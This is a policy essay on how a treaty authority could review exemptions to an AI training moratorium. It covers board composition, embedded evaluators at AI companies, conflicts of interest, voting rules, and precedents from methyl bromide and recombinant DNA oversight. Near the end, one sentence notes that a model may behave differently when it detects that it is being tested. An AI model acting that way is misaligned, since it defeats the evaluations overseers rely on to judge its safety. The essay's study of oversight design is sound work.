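For AI, the first stage would let reviewers screen out product development that applicants describe as research with little effort, by checking funding, contracts and publication plans before they study any code. It would also exclude most AI companies, even for useful safety research, since they could profit from what they learned. Where publication would spread methods for building stronger models, an authority could require the developer to share its results with vetted researchers instead. Passing this stage should never count as evidence of safety, because sincere scientists can still do dangerous experiments.

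### Where reviewers of the health model could disagree

The health institute would probably pass the London Protocol's first stage, since it is a public body and can promise to publish. It would probably fail the 2014 test if officials read the test strictly, because better diagnosis of rare diseases is important but hard to call urgently necessary for public health.

The most serious objection is that the institute could adapt an existing model. Further training of a public 50-billion-parameter model on all of the institute's medical data would take 6 × (5 × 10^10) × 10^12 = 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of what it requested. That would exceed the November draft's cap of 10^23 for post-training, but the institute could stay within both caps by using a third of its data. It might answer that it does not know what went into the public model, and that hospitals should not rely on a system with hidden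 flaws. A doctor on the review panel could find that persuasive, but a security expert could reply that 9 trillion tokens of general text might introduce hidden flaws too.

Reviewers could also disagree about how large a model the applicant needs. A run just under the treaty's cap might train a model with 29 billion parameters on 5.7 trillion tokens. Suppose pilot runs suggest that this model would misdiagnose 10 per cent of difficult cases, against 9 per cent for the larger one. Over a million such cases, the smaller model would misdiagnose 10,000 more patients. One reviewer might consider it adequate, and another might not be willing to accept the extra errors to stay under a cap that was set at a round number.

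To address risk, the institute could point out that the public models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B each took more FLOP to train than it is requesting. But if training efficiency triples every year, its run would be equivalent to one that used about 9 × 10^24 FLOP a year earlier, which is more than either model took. The institute could limit this gain by using only older, approved techniques. It could also remove detailed virology from the training data to make the model less useful for weapons, though this might make the model worse at diagnosing infections.

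The shared-benefit test conflicts with security. Giving foreign hospitals copies of the model would spread the benefit most widely, but then nobody could control later training. If the institute keeps the only copy, the hospitals depend on its goodwill and have to send patient data abroad. A binding promise to serve them on equal terms might satisfy some reviewers, but probably not a government that distrusts the institute's home country.

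Based on this application, the authority should refuse the full run. It could instead permit the 3 × 10^23 FLOP adaptation of a public model and set the standard for adequate diagnosis in advance. If the adapted model did not meet that standard, the institute could apply again with the evidence about the alternative that was missing from its first application.

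## Composing the technical review board

Reviewers could reasonably disagree about the health institute's application, so the technical review board's advice to the deciding authority would depend partly on who sat on the board. A government that controlled the appointments could influence many cases before anyone applied.

### The expertise a board needs

A board of nine could cover the main subjects. The table shows what its members would check in the institute's application.

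| Expertise | Seats | Questions about the health model |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | 2 | Does the project need 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and does the code match the description? |
| Evaluation | 2 | Do the pilot tests support the forecast, and would later tests reveal dangerous abilities? |
| Security | 2 | Could twelve staff at an offline site keep the model from thieves? |
| Applicant's field | 1 | Would an adapted public model diagnose rare diseases well enough? |
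| Public interest | 2 | Who would benefit, and who would bear the risk? |

The field specialist would change with each application. One vote for the field is probably enough, because a medical researcher reviewing a medical application may want a similar exemption next year and so has a reason to be generous. Other specialists could answer the board's questions without voting.

The public-interest members might be a lawyer and a public health official. The US Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee likewise reserved seats for people outside the science it oversaw. Two such members can support each other when seven specialists agree on something neither finds convincing.

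### How the UN chose its scientific panel on AI

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a recent example of governments appointing AI experts together. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. The rules are in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025):

- The Secretary-General holds an open call with published criteria and recommends 40 people, whom the General Assembly appoints for three years.
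- Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality. Members must keep their disclosures up to date.
- No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve.
- One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one.

Three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the UN's scientific panel on AI, according to the Inquirer. The United States still objected to "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the panel. Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia, as Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports. The resolution establishing the panel requires members to disclose conflicts of interest but has no rule for handling them. Such a rule matters more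 for a board that rules on particular companies' projects than for a panel that summarises research once a year.

An open call for experts and a pool of about 40 would both suit a review board. For each application, the board's secretariat could draw nine members from the pool by lot, taking a set number from each kind of expertise, so that applicants would not know in advance whom to lobby. The limit on members who share an affiliation would have to be tighter than for a panel of 40, because two colleagues make up 5 per cent of such a panel but 22 per cent of a board of nine.

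Board members' terms should also overlap. All 40 members of the UN's scientific panel on AI serve from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. If all the members of a review board left on the same day, the board would lose its experience of earlier cases, so it would be better to replace a third of them each year.

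### Embedded evaluators

Companies that would apply for exemptions hold much of the knowledge a board needs, because they publish little about how they train their newest models. Former employees know the methods, but they may own shares in the company or hope to go back. Academics have fewer ties to the companies but often have to rely on what the companies tell them.

Amodei proposed in September that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company, with ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

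Anthropic's arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, began in October. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material, but readers could not check the reasoning.

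OpenAI chose four assessors in November: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of its six-week project:

- OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides on any request for more access.
- Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information.
- Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
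- A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full findings.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that assessors would have access comparable to an employee's, but Transluce itself says that the access provided is not comparable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme fell short of the promise. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), one safety researcher complained that the assessors could not read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to staff. If an employee contacts Apollo's team without prior approval, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it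 expects to deepen the arrangements.

The comparison with bank supervisors overstates the evaluators' authority, because a supervisor has legal powers, while an AI company can end its evaluators' access. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, makes this objection and adds that METR is too small for the job. A moratorium could give evaluators more authority by making their access a condition of the exemption and letting the board, not the applicant, choose them. The applicant might object to a named person for a stated reason, such as a job with a competitor, but the board would rule on the objection.

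Embedded evaluators would be more useful to the board as witnesses than as voting members. After months inside a company, they know its work better than a visitor could, but they have also made friends there and may have to defend their own earlier judgements.

### Conflicts, pay and secrets

More than a hundred researchers and leaders of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter opposes using evaluators that AI companies own or govern, that do other significant business with those companies, or whose pay depends on their findings. It also calls for evaluators to be protected from retaliatory lawsuits and to keep their funding after an unflattering report.

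The forum's more detailed standard, AEF-1, has gaps. One question in its checklist is whether evaluators work for the company while evaluating it. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that this misses people who have just left the company, have recently advised it or are discussing a job there. During METR's assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet the checklist correctly recorded no simultaneous employment. Ties to a competitor can matter just as much. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, a year before Goodfire agreed to assess OpenAI.

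The scientific journal PNAS asks authors to disclose competing interests from the previous 48 months. A review board could bar anyone with a financial tie that recent from voting, but in AI the rule would exclude many of the people who know current methods. If training efficiency triples every year, as Scher and colleagues assume, it improves about 81-fold in four years, and an engineer who had been out of the field that long would have missed all of those advances.

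When two American cardiology societies write treatment guidelines, a member with a tie to an affected company, or to one with a competing product, can join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations concerned. An AI board could make a similar compromise by hearing from current and recent employees and then asking them to leave before it deliberates. They could still mislead the voting members, so the board would need staff who could rerun some of the applicant's experiments.

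Pay creates conflicts of interest too. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, while acknowledging that pooled or government funding would be better. Many evaluators are small organisations that could easily come to depend on one company, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. A board could avoid most of these conflicts by paying its members from a common fund of flat application fees.

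Unpaid volunteers could not do the board's work. If 80 applications a year needed a licence and nine members each spent five days on every application, the board would need 3,600 days of work a year. Split among a pool of 40 people, that is 90 days each, which few could give on top of a full-time job.

Members would also need clearance to see secret code and data. A government that cleared its own nationals could keep out independent critics. If governments could also reject foreigners, the United States and China could exclude each other's experts. The treaty organisation should therefore do its own vetting and let governments object only with evidence. Members could read the most sensitive files at the applicant's site, on computers with no outside connection, and submit a full report to the deciding authority. Only the public version of that report should be redacted.

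### Critical-use exemptions for methyl bromide

The fullest precedent for expert review of exemptions from a global ban concerns methyl bromide, an ozone-damaging gas that farmers used to kill pests in soil and stored food. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, developed countries had to stop producing and importing it by 2005 and developing countries by 2015, except for quarantine treatments and uses that the parties agreed were critical.

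An exemption went through these steps:

1. Growers applied to their own government, which decided what to nominate and how many tonnes to request.
2. The Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee, a group of experts from many countries, reviewed each nomination. Its parent body, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, sent recommendations to the parties.
3. Government delegates discussed the recommendations at a mid-year meeting, and the committee could revise them if a government supplied more information.
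4. The annual meeting of all the parties approved an amount for each use.
5. The government shared out the approved amount among its users.

In the United States, each round took up to three years, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's page *Critical Use Exemption Information*.

The parties had agreed the criteria in 1997, in the UN Environment Programme's *Decision IX/6*. A use was critical only if losing methyl bromide would significantly disrupt a market and the user had no technically and economically feasible alternative that was acceptable for health and the environment. Even then, a country could produce or import methyl bromide only if existing stocks were insufficient and users had taken all feasible steps to reduce their use and emissions. Developed countries also had to show that they had research programmes to find and introduce alternatives.

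The expert panel reviewed all of these conditions except market disruption, which the decision left to the nominating government. The equivalent for AI would be to let the applicant's own government decide whether a training run was necessary. The research condition is a better model. The rules could require an applicant for repeated exemptions to spend part of its budget on finding a method that needs less training.

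The United States was the largest user, with more than half of the tonnage that the parties exempted for 2005. The EPA gives the American amounts as percentages of a baseline, the country's 1991 consumption of about 25,500 tonnes. The tonnages below are approximate conversions.

| Year | Nominated, % of baseline | Approved, % of baseline | Nominated, tonnes | Approved, tonnes | Share of request approved |
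|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 39 | 37 | 10,000 | 9,400 | 95% |
| 2006 | 35 | 32 | 8,900 | 8,200 | 91% |
| 2007 | 29 | 26 | 7,400 | 6,600 | 90% |
| 2008 | 23 | 21 | 5,900 | 5,400 | 91% |
| 2009 | 19.5 | 16.7 | 5,000 | 4,300 | 86% |
| 2010 | 13.4 | 12.7 | 3,400 | 3,200 | 95% |
| 2011 | 9.4 | 8.1 | 2,400 | 2,100 | 86% |
| 2012 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 87% |
| 2013 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 640 | 560 | 88% |

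The parties never cut an American request by more than about 14 per cent in these years. Approved use still fell by 94 per cent, mainly because the government asked for less each time. Yearly review probably helped, since growers had to keep explaining why alternatives that worked elsewhere would not work for them. But alternatives were also getting better and cheaper, so the committee's reviews were not the only cause of the decline.

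The request for 2005 caused the worst dispute. The treaty had limited American consumption to 30 per cent of the baseline in 2003 and 2004, so an exemption of 39 per cent would have let it rise in the year the ban began. The parties failed to agree at their regular meeting in November 2003. They then held informal consultations in Buenos Aires and Montreal, which UNEP recorded, followed by an extraordinary meeting in March 2004. At that meeting they approved 35 per cent but limited new production and imports to 30 per cent, with the rest to come from stocks. A supplementary request later brought the total to 37 per cent.

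An American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, then sued the EPA, arguing that it had allowed too much new production when large stocks already existed. In 2006 a federal appeals court ruled that the parties' decisions were not law that US courts could enforce. An AI treaty should require its members to write exemption limits into their own law. Otherwise, a lenient regulator could ignore the board's conditions.

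After the early rounds, governments also wanted the committee to give clearer reasons for its recommendations and to include more members who could judge whether an alternative was affordable. Many of the people who knew most about fumigation also worked for growers, suppliers or the governments that made the nominations. The parties began to review the committee's procedures at the extraordinary meeting and adopted changes in November 2004. These called for a wider range of expertise, including agricultural economics, and for the committee to state its standard assumptions, such as the dose a field needs. In 2012 the parties adopted guidelines for the panel and its committees on disclosing interests and stepping aside over conflicts of interest, and limited appointments to renewable four-year terms.

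UNEP's *Decision XVII/9* also required a yearly report listing the amounts nominated, agreed, and licensed or used for each purpose. An AI board could publish the same figures in FLOP. If developers regularly used only half of what the authority approved, reviewers would know that the applications were inflated.

The committee could refuse small requests as well as trim large ones. Canada had received 5.261 tonnes of methyl bromide a year since 2011 for strawberry plants on Prince Edward Island. It argued that the main alternative, chloropicrin, might contaminate drinking water. According to Tateya's *Methyl Bromide Overseas Circumstances*, the committee did not recommend the 2017 request because the methyl bromide product already in use was 40 per cent chloropicrin, the water had stayed clean, and Canada had not funded research on alternatives since 2014. Canada put the request on hold at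 the 2015 meeting, but UNEP reports that the parties later approved the same amount for 2019. Exemptions were very small by then. The only amount agreed for 2020 at the 2018 meeting was 28.98 tonnes for Australian strawberry plants.

A review board for AI could copy most of this procedure, but it could not reduce the amounts requested in the same way. Using ten per cent less methyl bromide does roughly ten per cent less damage to the ozone layer, whereas a training run with ten per cent fewer FLOP produces almost the same model. A compromise on the size of a run could therefore satisfy the negotiators without making anyone much safer.

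### How many votes an application should need

Suppose that nine members judge an application independently and that each is right 70 per cent of the time. The probability that exactly *k* of them are right is:

C(9, *k*) × 0.7^*k* × 0.3^(9 − *k*)

Here C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members from nine. Under simple majority, a bad application passes if at least five members are wrong. Adding up those cases gives a 9.9 per cent chance that it passes, compared with 30 per cent for a single reviewer. Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, describes this advantage of groups. If members are right less than half the time, a larger group is more likely to be wrong than a smaller one.

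If approval requires six votes, only 2.5 per cent of bad applications pass, but the share of good ones approved falls from 90 per cent to 73 per cent.

Whether the six-vote rule is worthwhile depends on the applications. If 20 out of 100 are bad, a simple majority would approve about two bad ones and 72 good ones. The six-vote rule would approve an average of about 0.5 bad ones and 58 good ones, so it prevents about 1.5 bad approvals but rejects 14 more good projects. The stricter rule is therefore better if the harm from a bad approval is more than about nine times the benefit of a good project. That seems likely for a frontier training run.

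These results hold only if the members make their mistakes independently. Members who share an employer may have learned the same methods and developed the same blind spots. The next table assumes that some members always vote together, while each member is still right 70 per cent of the time.

| Members who always vote together | Bad approved, five votes needed | Bad approved, six votes needed | Good approved, five votes needed | Good approved, six votes needed |
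|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 2.5% | 90% | 73% |
| Two | 12.6% | 4.0% | 87% | 71% |
| Four | 25% | 14% | 75% | 68% |
| All nine | 30% | 30% | 70% | 70% |

If four of the nine members vote together, the board approves more bad applications, even under the six-vote rule, than nine independent members would by simple majority. If all nine rely on the same misleading test results, the board is no better than one reviewer under any voting rule.

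Disclosure forms should cover funders and past colleagues as well as current jobs, because board members with different employers may still have ties that lead them to make similar errors. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum that share funders and exchange staff, and notes that a METR board member was once a founding adviser to Transluce. Members from METR and Transluce might well disagree, but a board should not assume that their errors are unrelated.

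Secrecy can also make the whole board depend on a few members. If only two of the nine members have clearance to read the code, the other seven vote on those two members' summary, and a mistake in it may mislead everyone. Each subject area should have at least two cleared members who write separate assessments before they talk to each other. At least one of them should use tests that the board's own staff ran. Otherwise, both assessments could repeat the same error in the applicant's data.

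## How the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee handled exceptions

From 1975, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee in the United States advised the director of NIH on experiments that move genes from one species to another. It grew out of a moratorium scientists had imposed on themselves, and it worked from a list of prohibited experiments. It considered requests in public, unlike the officials who granted gain-of-function exceptions after 2014. The committee had to judge dangers that nobody had yet observed. An AI review board would have to do this more often than the methyl bromide committee, which reviewed uses of a chemical whose damage scientists could already measure.

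### The moratorium and the first rules

Recombinant DNA research joins DNA from different organisms and puts it into a living cell, which copies the DNA each time it divides. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from an animal tumour virus into a virus that infects E. coli, a bacterium found in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after a cancer researcher warned him that escaped bacteria might cause cancer in people (Pendorf, 1985, *Regulating the Environmental Release of Genetically Engineered Organisms*).

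In July 1974 Berg and other leading scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to defer certain experiments until they understood the hazards better or could contain them. It also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international conference. Compliance was voluntary, and the letter included no procedure for exceptions.

At the conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975, 150 people from 15 countries met. They recommended going ahead with most experiments under suitable containment, and the NIH committee first met the next day, according to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*.

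NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976, and they were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. They set four levels of physical containment, from the ordinary practices of a hospital laboratory (P1) to airtight cabinets that scientists reached into through gloves (P4). They also required biological containment, which meant using organisms that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, lists six kinds of experiment that researchers could not do even with the best containment:

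- using DNA from the more dangerous disease-causing organisms or from certain tumour viruses
- deliberately transferring genes for powerful toxins, such as botulinum toxin or snake venom
- making plant diseases more severe or able to infect more species
- releasing organisms that contain recombinant DNA into the environment
- giving microbes a drug resistance they do not acquire naturally, if this could undermine treatment
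- growing more than 10 litres of a culture whose recombinant DNA was known to make harmful products

The committee could make exceptions only to the 10-litre limit, for experiments "of direct societal benefit" that used appropriate equipment.

Donald Fredrickson, who ran NIH at the time, later regretted how rigid these rules were. His *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* reports that within six months they clearly needed revision, partly because the molecular biologists who drafted them had not consulted enough experts on infection. But NIH had not included a procedure for revising them, so they stayed practically unchanged for two and a half years. Researchers needed NIH's approval even to change a project already under way. The AI treaty drafts that leave deadlines and tests blank risk the same problem, because the authority would have to invent its procedure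 while applicants waited.

### How a request moved through the committee

The revised guidelines of December 1978 allowed the NIH director to make exceptions to the prohibitions. They also let anyone propose a change to the rules. Talbot describes the steps for such a proposal, and requests for exceptions took much the same route:

1. The applicant sent the request to NIH.
2. NIH published it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, at least 30 days before a committee meeting and invited comments.
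3. The committee discussed the request and the comments at an open meeting, where members of the public could speak.
4. The members voted on whether to recommend approval.
5. The NIH director made the decision and published it in the Federal Register. From June 1981 the head of one of NIH's institutes did this instead.

Changes to the guidelines came out about every three months. On that schedule, a request that just missed the notice deadline might wait four months for a hearing. That is a long wait for a small laboratory experiment but a reasonable one for a training run that takes months to prepare.

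NIH had already used public comment to revise the guidelines themselves. It mailed its 136-page proposal to more than 2,500 people, received 170 responses and held a hearing. It published the final version with an explanation of why it had accepted some suggestions and rejected others. Fredrickson thought the process had added a modest burden, but that even the fiercest critics could not complain that NIH had failed to consult the public.

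### What applicants asked for

Several companies wanted to exceed the 10-litre limit to manufacture drugs. NIH had no legal power over them, but they applied voluntarily. After the committee studied their proposals and recommended approval, NIH allowed large-scale production of human insulin, growth hormone, somatostatin and interferon. Irving Johnson's *Human Insulin from Recombinant DNA Technology* notes that insulin became the first commercial health care product made with the technology. In April 1980 NIH published general containment recommendations for large-scale work, so later applicants had a standard to follow.

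Other requests divided the committee. In 1983 it approved an experiment intended to help develop a dysentery vaccine, but only at P4. When the researchers asked to use P2 instead, the members voted 9 to 5 in favour, with 4 abstentions. Opponents warned that the work could contribute to biological weapons.

The best-known request came from Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos at the University of California, Berkeley. Some common bacteria make a protein that helps ice form on leaves. The two scientists had removed the gene for this protein and wanted to spray the altered bacteria, known as "ice-minus", on potato plants. They hoped the ice-minus bacteria would replace the natural ones and reduce frost damage, which cost American farmers $1 billion to $3 billion a year.

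This was a deliberate release, so the applicants needed an exception. At the first meeting, committee members raised questions about the environmental impact, and NIH deferred its decision. The applicants changed the proposal to address their concerns. The committee then unanimously recommended approval, and NIH approved the release in 1983. NIH had already approved two other releases, of altered corn and of tomato and tobacco plants, but technical problems had stopped both.

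The committee later reviewed experiments that put new genes into people. In 1988 it split over the first of these, and on 18 October the NIH director, James Wyngaarden, sent the request back because he wanted a unanimous recommendation. The researchers supplied more data, and on 9 December the committee approved the experiment by 13 votes to 0, with one abstention. *Immersion in the search for effective cancer immunotherapies*, a memoir by one of the researchers, calls the demand for unanimity strange, since even his own group rarely agreed on contentious questions. A lawsuit delayed the work several more months, and the first patient received treatment on 22 May 1989.

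Wyngaarden had in effect given every member a veto that the guidelines did not provide. A director uneasy about a split vote could instead ask the minority to write down what evidence would change their minds. The applicant would then know what to supply, and one stubborn member could not block the request indefinitely.

### Outsiders, local committees and companies

The committee began with 14 members, all scientists. In 1976 it asked for two outsiders, and NIH appointed a professor of government and a bioethicist. The 1978 revision increased the number of voting members to 25, at least six of whom had to know about subjects such as law, public attitudes, the environment or occupational health. It also moved the power to appoint members from the NIH director to the cabinet secretary responsible for health. Federal agencies sent representatives who could speak but not vote.

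Berg and several other scientists protested, according to the National Library of Medicine, because they feared that laypeople would not understand the science. The experience of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suggests that they were too pessimistic. In 1976 its city council halted research at the two highest containment levels at Harvard and MIT for six months and appointed a review board that included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating oil business. None of them knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions, and the council agreed.

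Each university also had its own institutional biosafety committee, which reviewed routine experiments. From 1978, at least two members had to come from outside the institution and represent the surrounding community. Researchers had at first resisted local control because they did not want colleagues second-guessing their experiments. But sending everything to NIH caused delays, and the 1978 revision began to return responsibility to the institutions.

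Congress considered 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 but passed none, so the guidelines never became binding on private companies. In 1980 NIH added a section on voluntary compliance, and by 1983, 51 companies had registered their biosafety committees. According to Pendorf, companies complied because following the only existing standards would help them defend themselves if sued and might discourage cities from passing stricter rules. These reasons would not stop a company from going ahead without approval if it expected a large enough profit, and a congressional report warned that some might skip the review to avoid costly delays.

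### How prohibitions became exemptions

An exception let one prohibited experiment go ahead, whereas the guidelines stopped applying to any class of experiments that NIH made "exempt". Making a class exempt is closer to raising a training cap than to granting an exemption from one. The table is based on Talbot, Pendorf and Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress.

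| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| June 1976 | NIH prohibits six classes and allows exceptions only to the 10-litre limit |
| December 1978 | The director can make exceptions to the prohibitions, and some low-hazard experiments become exempt |
| January 1980 | Many researchers who use the K-12 strain of E. coli need to notify only their local committee |
| July 1981 | NIH exempts research with K-12 and a few other organisms |
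| April 1982 | NIH simplifies the remaining rules but keeps them mandatory for institutions it funds |
| By 1985 | About 90 per cent of experiments are exempt or need only local review |

The exemption for K-12 mattered most, because about 80 per cent of recombinant DNA studies used that strain. Large-scale work also came to need less review. The guidelines published in the Federal Register (1994) let a local committee approve experiments with cultures of more than 10 litres. By 1998 the ban with exceptions had become a licensing system, in which the most sensitive experiments, called "major actions", needed 15 days of public comment, committee review and approval by the NIH (NIH, 1998).

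One explanation for the looser rules is that NIH learned from evidence. In June 1977 experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that K-12 was harmless and that adding recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. NIH also paid for experiments to measure the risks. By 1983 researchers had produced millions of recombinant DNA clones in thousands of laboratories, and Talbot reported that nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard. *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops* likewise attributes the change to a better understanding of the risks.

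Critics saw the same changes as a loosening of safeguards under pressure. In 1979 and 1980 some wrote to the government that weakened bacteria had survived longer in tests than expected, and that industry was pressing for exemptions from the 10-litre limit. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, a history of the European side of the debate, describes coordinated efforts by NIH and European scientific bodies to relax the American rules. It also reports that the 1978 guidelines suggested shifting the burden of proof to people who wanted special precautions. Under the 1976 rule, containment would start high and come down only when substantial new information justified it.

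The committee resisted some of this pressure. In 1981 two prominent biologists, David Baltimore and Allan Campbell, proposed making the guidelines voluntary. In February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 for an alternative that kept them mandatory. But several of the comments NIH received were about politics rather than danger. One scientist wrote that the public was "not yet ready for voluntary Guidelines", and Baltimore worried that cities might respond with stricter rules of their own.

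The evidence explains the relaxation for K-12 well, because the Falmouth workshop came four years before the full exemption and the strain's safety record has held up. The shift in the burden of proof is harder to defend, because it would have loosened the rules even where no evidence existed. An AI authority could avoid this by keeping the burden of proof on developers throughout and creating a general authorisation only after a set number of similar licensed runs with published results.

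### Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler

Opponents challenged the ice-minus experiment in court before the field test took place. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires a federal agency to prepare a detailed study of any major action that would significantly affect the environment. If the agency expects no significant effect, it normally has to publish a shorter environmental assessment that supports this conclusion with evidence. In September 1983 the Foundation on Economic Trends, led by the activist Jeremy Rifkin, and several other plaintiffs sued because NIH had prepared neither document.

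In May 1984 a district court blocked the Berkeley experiment and barred NIH from approving any other release. The court thought NIH had "embarked on an ad hoc program" of approvals, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1984). On 27 February 1985 the D.C. Circuit ruled on the appeal in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), agreeing that NIH had not paid the "rigorous attention to environmental concerns" that the law required. It upheld the ban on the experiment until NIH completed an adequate assessment, but lifted the ban on approving other releases.

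The approval failed in court despite the committee's unanimous vote, because NIH had documented so little of its reasoning. Kimball (1985), in *Deliberate Release of Genetically Altered Frost Inhibiting Bacteria*, found that the committee's minutes covered the spread of the bacteria in a single sentence: few living cells would travel, and natural processes would limit their survival. The director then declared, without further documentation, that there was no significant risk. The court rejected the applicants' argument that similar bacteria already existed in nature, because the new bacteria were intended to be more stable and competitive.

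NIH had published a full environmental study of its guidelines in 1977, but that study assumed containment would keep organisms in the laboratory. Its reasoning did not apply to the releases that the director was later allowed to permit. AI exemptions could create the same gap. If a moratorium's safety analysis assumes that large models never leave monitored sites, an exemption that lets hospitals hold copies needs its own analysis.

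The ruling also bound only NIH and the university, so a private company with no federal funding could still release altered organisms without NIH's approval. Local governments had some power to restrict such releases. *Deliberate Release* (1988) reports that in 1986 the supervisors of Monterey County, California, imposed a moratorium that forced an ice-minus test to move elsewhere. The first approved field test of genetically altered bacteria began only in 1987, four years after NIH had approved the Berkeley experiment. A proper assessment in 1983 would probably have taken much less time.

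### The end of case-by-case review

By the early 1980s the committee had less laboratory research to review, and it gradually turned to gene transfer in patients. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulated those trials too, so researchers faced two federal reviews. In 1995 NIH and the FDA agreed to decide together which trials the committee should examine. In July 1996 NIH proposed abolishing the committee, but after public comment it instead proposed cutting the membership from 25 to 15 (Federal Register, 1996).

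A patient's death in a gene therapy trial in 1999 brought renewed scrutiny. The Institute of Medicine later advised NIH to limit the committee to truly novel trials, and in 2016 NIH let local review bodies judge whether a trial needed the committee's attention, according to *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight*. In August 2018 NIH proposed to end the reviews because they duplicated existing regulation, and the change took effect in April 2019. The NIH Office of Science Policy's *April 2019 Amendment of the NIH Guidelines* (2019) explains that NIH would no longer convene the committee to review individual trials.

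The original moratorium lasted seven months, but the committee it led to reviewed cases for more than four decades. NIH could end these reviews because the FDA and local committees were already doing similar work. If an AI moratorium's review board closed when the moratorium ended, there might be no other body to examine large training runs.

### What would carry over to AI training

People have compared AI with recombinant DNA for years. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, on the fiftieth anniversary of the Asilomar conference, lists AI among the technologies that have prompted the question "Is this another Asilomar moment?" Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* draws lessons from the conference for AI regulation and mentions technology leaders' calls for a moratorium. The conference gets most of the attention, and Michigan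 Public (2025) reported that it had become almost mythical, but the committee's later work is more useful for designing exemptions.

Even biologists found it hard to repeat the 1975 agreement. At an anniversary summit in February 2025, participants drafted separate appeals on subjects including AI and synthetic biology. Each appeal needed support from only 10 per cent of attendees, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. Bossu (2025), in *The Asilomar 2025 conference, a pipe dream*, criticised the meeting for failing to produce a joint statement.

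The committee could learn quickly because thousands of laboratories were doing small, similar experiments. If 10,000 comparable experiments take place without an accident, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of about 0.03 per cent on the accident rate. For 50 exempted training runs without an accident, the limit is about 6 per cent. Even that limit is valid only if the runs are alike, and each new frontier model may have abilities that earlier ones lacked. An AI authority should therefore be much slower than the committee was to turn exemptions for large general-purpose models into a general authorisation.

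Biologists could also measure the hazard they feared most. For the second level of biological containment, researchers had to show that no more than one in 100 million copies of a marker gene survived outside special laboratory conditions. Nobody has a comparable test for whether an AI model will be safe, and a model may behave differently when it detects that researchers are testing it.

NIH's power came mainly from its funding. *Innovation in biosafety oversight* explains that an institution that accepts federal funds for recombinant DNA research must follow the guidelines in all such research, including privately funded projects. Frontier AI companies do not depend on research grants, but a moratorium authority could get similar leverage by controlling access to chips and data centres, with the power to cut off a company's other projects after one unapproved training run.

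Military rivalry had little effect on the committee's work. In June 1982 it decided against adding a ban on developing biological weapons to the guidelines, because a 1972 treaty already prohibited them. The Soviet Union was secretly violating that treaty, but a committee of American advisers could not have discovered this. No equivalent treaty covers AI, and the United States and China both expect military advantages from it. Their governments would need to inspect each other's exempted training runs, whereas NIH could mostly rely on what researchers told it.

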